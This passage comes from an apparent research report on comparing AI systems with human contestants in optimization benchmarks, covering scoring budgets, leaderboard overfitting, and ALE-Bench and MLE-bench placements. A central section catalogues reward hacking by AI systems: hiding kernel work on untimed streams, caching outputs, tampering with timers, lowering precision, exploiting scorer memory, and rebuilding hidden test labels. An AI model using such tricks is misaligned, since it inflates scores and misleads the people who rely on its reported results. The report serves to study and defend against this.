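Equal budgets are the right rule for comparing search methods, since otherwise the winner may just be the method with the largest budget. The rule is harder to defend when comparing AI with people. A person can't write 800 programs in an afternoon, and a delivery company has no reason to care how many attempts it took to find a shorter route. From this point of view, being able to run many trials at low cost is part of an AI system's ability, and limiting the number of trials hides a real advantage. For the cost of one expert attempt at a TasteVal task, Opus 5.5 could make 32 attempts and submit the best.

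This reply is convincing when scoring is fast, inexpensive and reliable, as it is for routes and most GPU kernels. It is weaker when each trial needs hours of computation or a laboratory, because a faster model doesn't reduce the time or cost of a trial. The reply also depends on the system being able to recognize its best attempt. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring rule, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with scores, so the lower figure probably understates how the model would compare with people under the same conditions.

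A test maker can plot the best score against cost for each search method and for plain sampling from the same model. The plot shows a buyer what a given sum achieves. In FrontierCS 2, for example, the leading agent depends on the spending limit. The horizontal distance between a method's curve and the sampling curve shows how much money the method saves in reaching the same score. If the curves coincide, the method does no better than repeated sampling.

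## Do scores hold up on unseen instances?

A long search produces many scores, and the contestant submits the program with the best one. That score is usually better than the program would get on new instances, so test makers divide their instances into two sets. Contestants see their scores on the *public instances* while they work, and the *private instances* are used only for the final ranking. A program can do better on the public instances because its author tuned it to their peculiarities, or because it was the luckiest of many programs that are about equally good.

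### The luckiest of a hundred

Suppose a contestant has written 100 programs, each of which would average 1,000 points over all the instances the test's generator could produce. A program's score on a single instance varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 70 points, so its average over 50 public instances has a standard deviation of 70/√50, or about 10 points. If this variation follows a bell curve and is independent from program to program, the best of the 100 averages is about 2.5 standard deviations above 1,000. The contestant sees a score of about 1,025, submits that program, and gets about 1,000 on fresh instances.

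| Equally good candidates | Excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In points, with 50 public instances | In points, with 2,000 public instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 25 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 5 |

Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score still makes sense. If the programs' true averages also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the visible winner leads the average program by about 35 points, of which about 18 reflect a real difference in quality. The contestant should submit that program but, instead of quoting its visible score, run it once more on fresh instances to get an unbiased one.

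### Learning from the scores

A contestant who uses earlier scores to build the next submission can inflate the result much more. In a competition with 10,000 yes-or-no predictions, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 1,000 lists of coin flips. The best list would get about 51.6% right. But each score also gives a little information about the hidden answers. If the contestant reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then combines all 1,000 lists by majority vote, the combined list would get about 60% right on these 10,000 rows and 50% on any others.

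In a routing contest, the milder equivalent is to tune a program's settings to the 50 visible maps. Contestants who have the map generator can avoid this by making thousands more maps and tuning on those.

### How contests keep instances back

AtCoder's long contests last one to two weeks. According to Imajuku and colleagues, contestants get an input generator for local testing, and the online judge runs each submission on 50 to 300 hidden cases to produce a provisional ranking. After the deadline, a *system test* scores submissions on a larger set of new inputs. Under the rules for AtCoder Heuristic Contest 066, contestants must wait 30 minutes between submissions, and only their last valid one goes to the system test. The *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* cut the wait to five minutes but kept the other rules. Even a 30-minute wait allows 336 submissions a week, so most of the protection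 against overfitting to the provisional cases comes from the new inputs.

The rule about the last submission also matters, because it makes contestants choose a program before they see any private result. If the judge ran all 336 programs on the private instances and kept the best result, the private score would contain the same kind of luck as the public one.

AtCoder's short contests, of about four hours, are less strict. The provisional ranking is also the final one. AtCoder confirmed that one such contest had no system test and a five-minute wait between submissions, which allows at most 49 submissions. Private scores can also be noisy. In a contest about moving containers with cranes, AtCoder found that some programs took over 40% longer in the system test than before, and reran every submission. In a contest with a thousand people, the winner is probably both good and somewhat lucky,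 even if each person submits only one program.

Kaggle can't generate new data on demand, so it splits a fixed test set into public and private rows. Contestants receive all the rows without labels and submit predictions for each one, without knowing which are public. The public leaderboard shows only the score on the public rows, and the private rows decide the ranking after the deadline. According to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), Kaggle also limits how often contestants may submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores.

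### How much feedback is safe?

Data that a test maker keeps back for evaluation is called a *holdout*. Dwork and colleagues studied in 2015 what happens when researchers reuse one adaptively, meaning that earlier results influence what they test next. The answer depends on how much information about the holdout reaches them. If the feedback could have taken only *M* different forms, the contestant could have ended up with at most *M* different programs. For scores between 0 and 1 on *n* holdout examples, all of these programs' scores are then, with probability 1 − δ, within

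√(ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*))

of their true values. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, work out a case with 5,000 examples and 50 submissions, where the contestant learns only whether each submission beat the best so far. If there are seven improvements, counting the first submission, the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. The guaranteed error is then at most 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the contestant sees the exact accuracy each time, each answer can take 5,001 values, and the same formula guarantees only about 21 points. The actual error may be much smaller, since the formula covers even a contestant who deliberately decodes the feedback.

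Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm limits the information in this way. The organizer chooses a step size, for example one percentage point of error, and treats each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the holdout.
2. If it is more than one step below the displayed best, round it to the nearest step and display it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

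Suppose the best error rate displayed is 20%. A submission at 19.5% gets the answer "20%", and one at 18.7% gets "19%". After that, the next improvement has to be below 18%. The display can change only about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. Nearly all the lists of coin flips would get the same answer, so there would be almost nothing to combine in the majority vote.

For *k* submissions and *n* test examples, Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most like (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), while the error of ordinary leaderboards can grow like √*k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Ladder's bound by 1.26, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow tenfold. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best result so far, since nobody learns the score of a submission that fails to improve on it. Halving the error bound takes about eight times as many examples.

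Blum and Hardt also tried a version that sets its own step size by requiring a statistically significant improvement. It withstood a deliberate attack that quickly made a Kaggle-style leaderboard inaccurate. It also ranked submissions from a real Kaggle competition in nearly the same order as Kaggle had. But a contestant with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same should apply to a team of AI agents with separate leaderboard entries that share their scores.

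### How much overfitting happened on Kaggle?

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined how often overfitting happens in practice by comparing public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Contestants had seen only the public scores, so a public score well above the private one would suggest overfitting.

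They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. They plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy, and in all but one competition the trend was close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. Then they looked only at the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most closely adapted to the public rows. In two of the four competitions with the most submissions, this group was off the diagonal by about one percentage point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher.

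Finally, they calculated how often a random split of the test rows would produce gaps as large as those observed. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict in most of the competitions they examined closely, especially among top submissions. This is some evidence of overfitting, but with about 200,000 test rows even a tiny gap is statistically detectable. The practical effect was small, even in a competition with 35,247 submissions.

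Five accuracy competitions had much larger gaps. In one, the organizers hadn't split the rows at random. Another had about 4,000 test rows, but they came from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had only 90 to 209 rows. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 10,000 test examples as protection. Even small gaps can reorder a leaderboard when many contestants have nearly equal scores, so the findings give more reason to trust the scores than the rankings.

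### Validation and test scores of AI agents

This result may not carry over to AI agents. The 35,247 submissions came from many people, and Kaggle limited how fast each of them could submit, whereas an agent can score hundreds of candidates in a single run. Many agents also set aside part of the training data as a *validation set* for comparing candidates, and nobody checks how well they do this.

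In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran agents for 24 hours on each of 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. With the AIDE agent, validation results kept improving while test results leveled off and fell slightly. Choosing each run's final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method.

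Some of that difference is unavoidable, because choosing a program by its test score also rewards luck on the test set, and a method that can't see the test scores can't select for that luck. In another of their results, counting the best test score among an agent's top three candidates added about 10 points, but some of that gain likewise comes from having three chances.

Meta's follow-up suggests that much of the problem came from the way agents scored themselves. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an agent on 30 Kaggle competitions. One version chose how to split the data and reported its own validation scores, so a candidate program could rank first because its split was easy. For the other, the researchers fixed the split, hid the labels and calculated the scores outside the agent's workspace. They also set aside a further tenth of the training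 data for choosing the final program.

| Average percentile on the human leaderboard | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scores itself | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed evaluation, the final choice turned out about equally well whether it used the data that had guided the search or the untouched tenth. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, more than memorized data, had caused the earlier decline. The evidence is convincing that using the untouched tenth made little difference, but the effect of each of the other changes is less clear because the researchers made them together. External scoring should also have removed plain errors, such as a bug that gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data.

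Two other studies from 2026 found moderate or small gaps when the researchers controlled the evaluation. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on 18 research tasks in runs of 100 steps and kept the test data hidden until the end. Validation and test improvements differed by 0.025 to 0.045 on average, depending on the agent, while average test improvements were 0.13 to 0.19. The gap is far from negligible compared with the gains, but it includes cases where the test improvement was larger, so only part of it can be overfitting.

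Bertran and colleagues ran Claude-based agents on eight datasets for up to several hundred iterations. Validation and holdout results stayed close throughout. In a separate test on the five classification datasets, where agents were told only "better" or "not better", the two results differed by at most 1.9 percentage points. Across all eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well as those that saw full scores, so a leaderboard that withholds full scores may barely reduce an agent's performance.

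Their explanation is that successful strategies are simple. In 38 of 41 cases, another agent given only a 32-token description of the strategy, without the validation data, came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular dataset. The size of the validation sets probably helped too, since every set whose size was reported in examples had at least 5,000. With 5,000 examples, the best score among 100 classifiers with a true accuracy of 90% would be only about 91%.

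The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. Some trained directly on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Bertran and colleagues caught all 38 cases by checking whether short descriptions could reproduce the gains, but the check also wrongly flagged six of the other 64. A test maker with no fresh data could use the same check.

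Some recent studies still select the best of many scores. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a score after each of 100 attempts at a Kaggle task and reported the best score of the run, on a scale where 100 is the gold-medal threshold. Their agents can be compared with each other fairly safely because they all had the same number of attempts. Comparing them with human medalists requires a final score from rows that weren't used for feedback, because contestants won their medals on private rows.

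### When one instance is the whole task

Adapting a solution to one instance is fine when only that instance matters. The Waterloo team wanted the shortest tour of one particular set of Korean bars, so the tour doesn't need to work anywhere else. The same is true of the seven-row table in HorizonMath. The scorer measures such a solution exactly, with no noise that could inflate the best score among a million candidates, so testing on private instances would add nothing.

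Drawing a conclusion about a method requires testing it on unseen instances. A program that finds a record packing of 26 circles may do poorly with 27, so a claim that it is good at packing circles needs a test on other numbers of circles.

Whether a GPU kernel needs to perform well on unseen sizes depends on its use. A company that always multiplies matrices of one size can use a kernel that is fast only at that size, while a general-purpose library needs one that is fast at many sizes. Even with a single size, the fastest of 100 kernels may rank first only because of a lucky timing run. Timing that kernel again removes this advantage.

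## How do AI systems exploit the scoring code?

Timing a kernel again corrects for a lucky measurement, but it doesn't help if the timer misses part of the kernel's work every time. Researchers use *reward hacking* to mean raising the measured score by exploiting the scorer or its environment instead of improving the solution. The term describes what a program does and doesn't imply that a model meant to deceive anyone. Most published cases in optimization tasks concern GPU kernels.

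### Why open-ended scores are exposed

An exam score of 130% shows that something is wrong, but a kernel that appears to run 50 times as fast as PyTorch is harder to judge. It could be a breakthrough, the PyTorch code could be unusually slow, or the timer could be missing most of the work. The score is 50 in all three cases, and there is no expected answer to check it against.

Search makes this worse, because a single false result can get the top score and become the starting point for the next candidates. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on the model itself, because it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. In both cases, exploiting the loophole looks like progress, and often like the largest improvement in the run.

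An AI system can also raise its measured speedup by slowing down the reference program. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to attack KernelBench's scorer. One agent gave the reference program extra work before each timed run, and the scorer reported a 93,862-fold speedup.

### How false speedups arise

A graphics processor can run several queues of operations, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench's original timer measured only the main stream, so a program that moved its work to another stream seemed to finish almost at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found this loophole while training a model to write fast kernels. They also describe programs that return a placeholder and do the real computation only when the scorer checks the output, after the timer has stopped.

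Other programs reuse saved results. A scorer has to run a kernel many times to get a stable average. If the input stays the same, the kernel can compute the answer once and return the saved copy after that. This happened in early runs of *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), where reported speedups sometimes exceeded 1,000x.

A submission that runs in the same process as the scorer can tamper with the measurement, for example by replacing the function that reports the elapsed time. A less drastic trick is to lower the precision by calculating with 16-bit numbers where the task calls for 32-bit ones, then converting the result back.

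Some programs avoid the task. The model in *Kevin* (2025) sometimes copied the reference code instead of writing a kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists several ways programs disguise this, such as including a kernel they never call, or running one and ignoring its output. Copying the reference code brings no speedup, but it is a safe way to get credit for a correct answer.

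Finally, a program can take advantage of the test inputs. KernelBench draws most of its inputs at random between 0 and 1. One of its tasks is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a kernel written by GPT-5.5 that detected the test input by its size and returned it unchanged. The answer was correct because the test contained no negative numbers, and the reported speedup was 374x.

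### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company claimed speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch's native and compiled kernels (quoted in Import AI, 2025). Sakana also released the kernels, and described the archive in its paper as a verified dataset.

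The kernels were public, and by 24 February Import AI had reported that a Twitter user had examined them and that some were bogus. Sakana published a correction, which Hackster added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Sakana said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that it could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper.

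The correction doesn't explain the memory exploit in detail. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a similar exploit in which a kernel does nothing but passes because the scorer reads its output from memory that already holds the right answer. The kernels in Sakana's archive had passed the company's checks, but the search had been optimizing against those same checks.

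Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarizes a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha said the preliminary corrected results were "closer to the 10% to 100% level". If these are gains in speed, the kernels were 1.1 to 2 times as fast as before, instead of 10 to 100 times. Lange, Ha and others later published robust-kbench, a version of the benchmark with stricter tests.

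### How common is it?

The published rates answer different questions, so the denominators matter.

| Source | Out of | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 250 kernels from a model trained on the faulty timer | 82 (33%), counting one loophole |
| METR, cited by Zhong and colleagues | o3's runs on RE-Bench | 30.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | about 4,060 submissions by kernel-writing agents | 589 (14.5%) |
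| *KernelBench-Verified* | 453 fast kernels that had already passed stricter tests | 4 (0.9%) |

All 82 kernels ran work on other streams that the timer did not measure, which raised the apparent overall speedup to 18x. Li and colleagues report an average speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x with a corrected timer and other safeguards. The 33% exploitation rate is probably higher than an ordinary model's, because the training had rewarded the loophole.

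METR's June 2025 figure is better evidence of what a model does without such training. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the same METR report and describes the behavior of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as spontaneous. Both models are from early 2025, so the figure shows that models exploit the scoring code in RE-Bench's tasks, but not how often current models do so.

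In SOL-ExecBench, 259 of the flagged submissions lowered the precision, 134 tampered with timing functions, 100 hid work on other streams, and 67 reused saved outputs. If each submission counts once, the other 29 were of rarer types. The true number of exploits could be higher if Lin and colleagues' checks missed some, or somewhat lower if the checks also flagged honest programs.

*KernelBench-Verified* repeats the correctness test with inputs three times as large, a hundred times smaller, and with reversed signs. These hidden inputs changed the results on 14% of the 250 problems, but that figure doesn't measure cheating alone because some of the failures were unintentional numerical errors. With the hidden inputs and a faster PyTorch baseline together, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Most of this drop came from the faster baseline, not from reward hacking. On sequences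 of operations, the new baseline alone lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it further to 0.85.

Other researchers define hacking much more broadly. *SpecBench* (2026) counts a task as hacked if the agent improves the public score without improving the private one. On ALE-Bench, this includes programs that merely overfit the public instances, which no change to the scoring code would prevent. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a similar approach on thousands of runs by three frontier models. Hacking rates under this broader definition aren't comparable with those in the table.

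### Recoverable labels in MLE-bench

A test can also leak its answers even when the scoring code works correctly. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI system that audits benchmarks for exploitable flaws, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks in May 2026. In MLE-bench, it found that an agent with internet access could rebuild the hidden test labels from public data in 74 of 75 Kaggle competitions. An agent that submitted those labels would get a perfect score without training a model.

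The labels are correct, so the scorer makes no mistake. Protecting the label files doesn't help, because the agent doesn't need to open them. Benchmark designers can close the leak by cutting off internet access, which also stops agents from downloading useful software and papers, or by using data that has never been public. BenchJack's result shows that the leak exists, but it doesn't show that any agent with a published MLE-bench score used it.

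### Defenses and their costs

The most basic defense is to run the submission and the scorer in separate processes, so the submission can't alter the clock or find the reference answer. This separation is hard to add to an existing benchmark. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken, nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But BenchJack then searched for new ones, and only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The patches that failed were mostly for benchmarks in which the agent and the scorer share an environment.

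The scorer can prevent programs from hiding work by waiting for every stream to finish before it stops the clock. Lin and colleagues went further and banned extra streams. The ban also rules out some legitimate optimizations, but they expect the loss to be small for the large kernels in language models.

Fresh random inputs make saved results useless. Li and colleagues check each kernel on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five, and SOL-ExecBench copies the input to a new place in memory before every timed run so a kernel can't recognize the input by its address. But random inputs can also hide errors. One KernelBench task multiplies about a billion random numbers by labels of +1 or −1 and ends by averaging the results. A kernel written by Kimi K2.6 paired the numbers with the wrong labels but passed even the hidden tests, because the error hardly changed the average over so many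 random numbers.

Stricter tolerances catch more kernels that improperly reduce precision, but they also reject legitimate ones. Adding a million numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and fast kernels have to change the order to work in parallel. When *KernelBench-Verified* cut the allowed error to a tenth, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. But its geometric mean speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the mean covers only kernels that pass and most of the rejected ones were slow.

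Physical limits, such as SOL-ExecBench's hardware bound, can substitute for the missing answer key. Li and colleagues had no such bound. If a kernel's speedup was above 3 or more than twice the previous record, they timed it again on a second processor and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. The second timing catches random glitches but not loopholes, because a loophole works on both processors. Neither the hardware bound nor the speedup thresholds catch a modest cheat, such as a kernel that appears 1.5 times as fast because it uses lower precision.

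Reading the code can catch such cases, but human review is slow and AI review is unreliable. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, reviewed the 453 fast kernels in *KernelBench-Verified*. Together they flagged 48 kernels but agreed on only six, and the researchers decided that two of those six were legitimate. SOL-ExecBench uses an AI judge on every submission and keeps human review for kernels that may become new baselines. Both kinds of review depend on readable code, but some agents submitted precompiled machine code, which hides what the program does.

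Test makers can also forbid cheating in the prompt, as *Agentic Kernel Optimization* does. Li and colleagues found that instructions alone didn't close the timing loophole, so they had to change the timer.

An alternative that takes more work is to measure something hard to fake. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) inserts each generated kernel into a real AI framework, then tests whether the whole system still gives accurate results and how fast it runs. A kernel that returns saved outputs would probably ruin the accuracy of the model that uses it. Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 code changes by hand and ended up with only 31 tasks.

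### Hacker-fixer loops

Zhong and colleagues automated repairs with three AI agents. The *hacker* tries to get a high score without solving the task. The *fixer* changes the scorer to block any exploit the hacker finds. The *solver* then attempts the task as intended, and the change stays only if the solver still passes. In KernelBench, where all tasks share a scorer, fixers could also copy each other's repairs.

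The loop ran for about 24 hours on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models then attacked the result. They either got a hint about a publicly known exploit or had to find their own.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original scorer | Hardened scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hints | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without hints | 76% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without hints | 61% | 0% |
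| Gemini 3.1 Pro, solving honestly | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, solving honestly | 90% | 92% |

The table's last two rows show results after an extra repair. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used KernelBench's reference program as the solver. That program contains no custom kernel, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked the standard way of submitting one. The scorer the loop produced rejected every honest attempt as well as every attack. In the repair, the fixer saw the failed honest attempts and relaxed two of the defenses.

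The zeros do not rule out smaller cheats. An attack counted as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12x, so one that made a kernel look five times as fast would not have counted. The hardened scorer could therefore still be unsafe for comparing kernels that differ by 20%. All the final attacks were on one task, matrix multiplication, although the other tasks share the scorer and would probably give similar results.

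The method worked less well on Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks with more varied scorers. Across 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for hinted attacks and from 39% to 17% for unhinted ones. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. One reason is that some scorers can't detect what they are supposed to check. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment this looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

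In a separate audit, Zhong and colleagues asked three frontier models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks and found working ones in 323, or 16%. That figure is the share of tasks an agent could cheat on if it tried, not how often agents cheat.

### When is a shortcut legitimate?

A surprising result may come from a clever solution that the rules did not exclude. In KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task, the model trained by Li and colleagues achieved a 64-fold speedup by skipping the multiplications by zero. This is ordinary good programming, since the code gives the right answer for every input the task allows.

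*KernelBench-Verified* allows a kernel to assume the exact size of its input, because programmers routinely do this to make kernels fast, but does not allow assumptions about the input's values. For example, a kernel that assumes all the numbers are positive would give wrong answers on valid inputs. In two cases, both AI judges wrongly labeled kernels written for a fixed size as hacks.

Three KernelBench tasks output zero for every input. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. The answers are mathematically correct, and a user would benefit from knowing that the computation is unnecessary, but the speedups don't measure skill at writing kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* removed these tasks instead of penalizing the model. It kept three others in which algebra reduces the computation but doesn't eliminate it.

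One of the four kernels that *KernelBench-Verified* counts as genuine hacks seems to me a closer call than that label suggests.

The kernel computes running products along rows of 32,768 numbers, stops as soon as a product reaches exactly zero, and leaves the rest of the row at zero. This gives the right answers for all ordinary inputs, because a product that has reached zero stays there unless a later entry is infinite or undefined. One AI judge was therefore wrong to object that the kernel would fail on larger numbers. The 4.3x speedup, however, depends heavily on the inputs. Random numbers between 0 and 1 shrink the product to zero within about 150 steps, but on other inputs the kernel might have to process the whole row.

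Test makers also disagree about ready-made libraries. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab counts it as reward hacking when a model calls a library routine instead of writing a kernel, while SOL-ExecBench accepts programs built on NVIDIA's libraries. Excluding library calls suits a test of whether a model can write kernels, while allowing them suits a buyer who only wants the fastest correct program.

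The most common dispute is over lowered precision. Many neural networks work just as well with less precise arithmetic, and SOL-ExecBench permits it on some problems if the results stay within tight tolerances. Zhong and colleagues set their threshold at 12 instead of 10 partly to leave out a few lower-precision kernels that they considered arguably legitimate. *KernelBench-Verified* avoids the dispute for one common format by letting the PyTorch baseline use it too, so a kernel gains nothing just by switching to it. The choice of rule greatly affects the published rates. Without the 259 precision cases, the share of flagged submissions in SOL-ExecBench would be about 8% instead of 14.5%.

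## How is an AI result placed on a past human leaderboard?

Even a valid score shows little about skill until researchers compare it with other scores. Past contests make this easy because the problem, the scorer and the final standings of hundreds of people already exist. Researchers give the AI system the problem, score its program on the contest's test cases, and look up where that score would have ranked.

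AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039, or AHC039, took place in November 2024. Contestants had four hours to write a program that draws a closed net on a map, using only horizontal and vertical edges. The net should enclose many target points and few penalty points, within limits on its length and number of corners. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lists the five best human scores:

| Place | Score |
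|---|---|
| 1 | 566,997 |
| 2 | 557,212 |
| 3 | 554,334 |
| 4 | 552,933 |
| 5 | 549,746 |

In 2025, an AI system called ALE-Agent wrote a program that scored 550,647. Four people had done better, so it would have placed fifth.

The lookup is this simple because AHC039 used absolute scoring. Under relative scoring, as *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out, a stored score goes out of date as soon as a competitor improves. People and AI systems have kept submitting to AHC025 since the contest ended, so *AgentDiscover* (2026) ranks a program against only the original entrants.

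### Replaying a contest in ALE-Bench

ALE-Bench, released in June 2025, automates the procedure for its 40 contests. Imajuku and colleagues copied AtCoder's judge as closely as public information allowed and ran it on rented Amazon servers with the same type of processor. Many contest programs keep searching until their time runs out, so a faster machine lets them find better solutions. Contests before the summer of 2023 used slightly slower machines, but when the team reran some solutions on the newer setup, the scores and rankings hardly changed.

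The AI system then enters a simulated, timed contest. It can read the problem, generate inputs and test programs any number of times, but it can submit only one program for final scoring. The full version of ALE-Bench scores that program on the same private test cases used for the original ranking.

ALE-Bench gives the AI system the AtCoder performance value that the person at the same rank received, because the same rank reflects a better performance in a strong field than in a weak one. Suppose two people tied for 41st with a performance of 2,200, and the next person, in 43rd place, received 2,180. Nobody came 42nd, so an AI system at that rank gets 2,190, halfway between the two values. AtCoder's calculation also uses the contestants' existing ratings, which ALE-Bench leaves out.

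AtCoder's more forgiving rating can flatter an AI system. In one of the first experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini spent four hours on each problem, revising its program after each test. Its rating of 2,104 would have put it in the top 11.8% of people, but its average performance of 1,520 was only in the top 22.3%. The distribution of its results explains the difference:

| Share of contests with a performance of at least | o4-mini | People rated 2,050–2,150 |
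|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| 2,400 | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The model had outstanding results about as often as people with the same rating, but good results much less often. Someone hiring a programmer for an unfamiliar problem would care more about the first row.

ALE-Agent, which Imajuku and colleagues built for the benchmark, did better. Its prompts described standard techniques such as simulated annealing, and it developed many candidate programs in parallel. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it averaged 1,879 on a ten-problem subset, in the top 6.8% of people, and cost about $100 per problem. These results are from mid-2025. A later version beat 804 people in a live contest, according to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*.

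Both systems did much better in short contests than in long ones. ALE-Agent averaged 2,285 in the short contests of its subset and 1,474 in the long ones. Across all 40 contests, o4-mini averaged 1,677 in the short ones and 1,307 in the long ones. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that an AI system can win a short contest by writing many programs (o4-mini wrote over 100 per problem and ALE-Agent about 1,000), while people devise more sophisticated solutions when they have a week or two. The weaker results in long contests could also partly reflect less working time, because every AI run ended after four hours, even on contests in which people had 199 to 367 hours.

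### Medals in MLE-bench

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-Bench*, applied the same idea to 75 Kaggle competitions. Their main measure is the share of competitions in which an agent would have won a medal of any color. Kaggle's thresholds depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
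| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

In a Kaggle competition with 1,315 teams, the top 12 win gold, which is 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field (2.63, rounded down to 2). A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10% of a competition that size, but only in the top 40% of a small one.

Unlike ALE-Bench, MLE-bench can't use the original test cases, because Kaggle doesn't release the hidden labels. Chan and colleagues instead split each competition's public training data into a new training set and a new test set. The agent therefore has less training data than the human teams had, and its score is compared with human scores from a different test set. Small differences between the two test sets matter most when the scores on the leaderboard are close together. The project's list of known issues includes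 three competitions in which the median score is very close to the top score. It also includes faulty splits. In a speech-recognition task, for example, the same speakers can appear in both the training and test data, which probably makes the test easier than the original.

The best agent in the October 2024 paper, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. The project's own leaderboard now lists this result as 17.1%. Later results are far higher, but the conditions vary:

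| Agent | Any medal | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview (October 2024) | 17.1% | 24 hours |
| MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro (February 2026) | 61.3% | 12 hours |
| Disarray with several models (February 2026) | 77.8% | 24 hours; its makers report that it uses leaked test labels |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 73.3% | 24 to 36 hours, H100 processors, one run per task |
| PRAXIST with DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 80.0% | as for Claude Code, but counting the best graded attempt |

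*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last two rows. Both agents could run up to eight experiments at once per task, each on an H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the recommended setup for MLE-bench is a single A10 with 24. The paper therefore doesn't compare its results with the public leaderboard.

PRAXIST's figure also depends on how its developers chose its submissions. For each task, they report the attempt with the highest official score among those that passed an integrity check, whereas a Kaggle team has to choose its final submissions before it sees any private scores. Toledo and colleagues gained 9 to 13 percentage points by choosing programs by test score, which is more than PRAXIST's lead over Claude Code. Five of Claude Code's tasks also ended without an accepted score and counted as failures.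 If it had won medals in all five, it would have tied PRAXIST at 60.

### Gold medals or percentiles?

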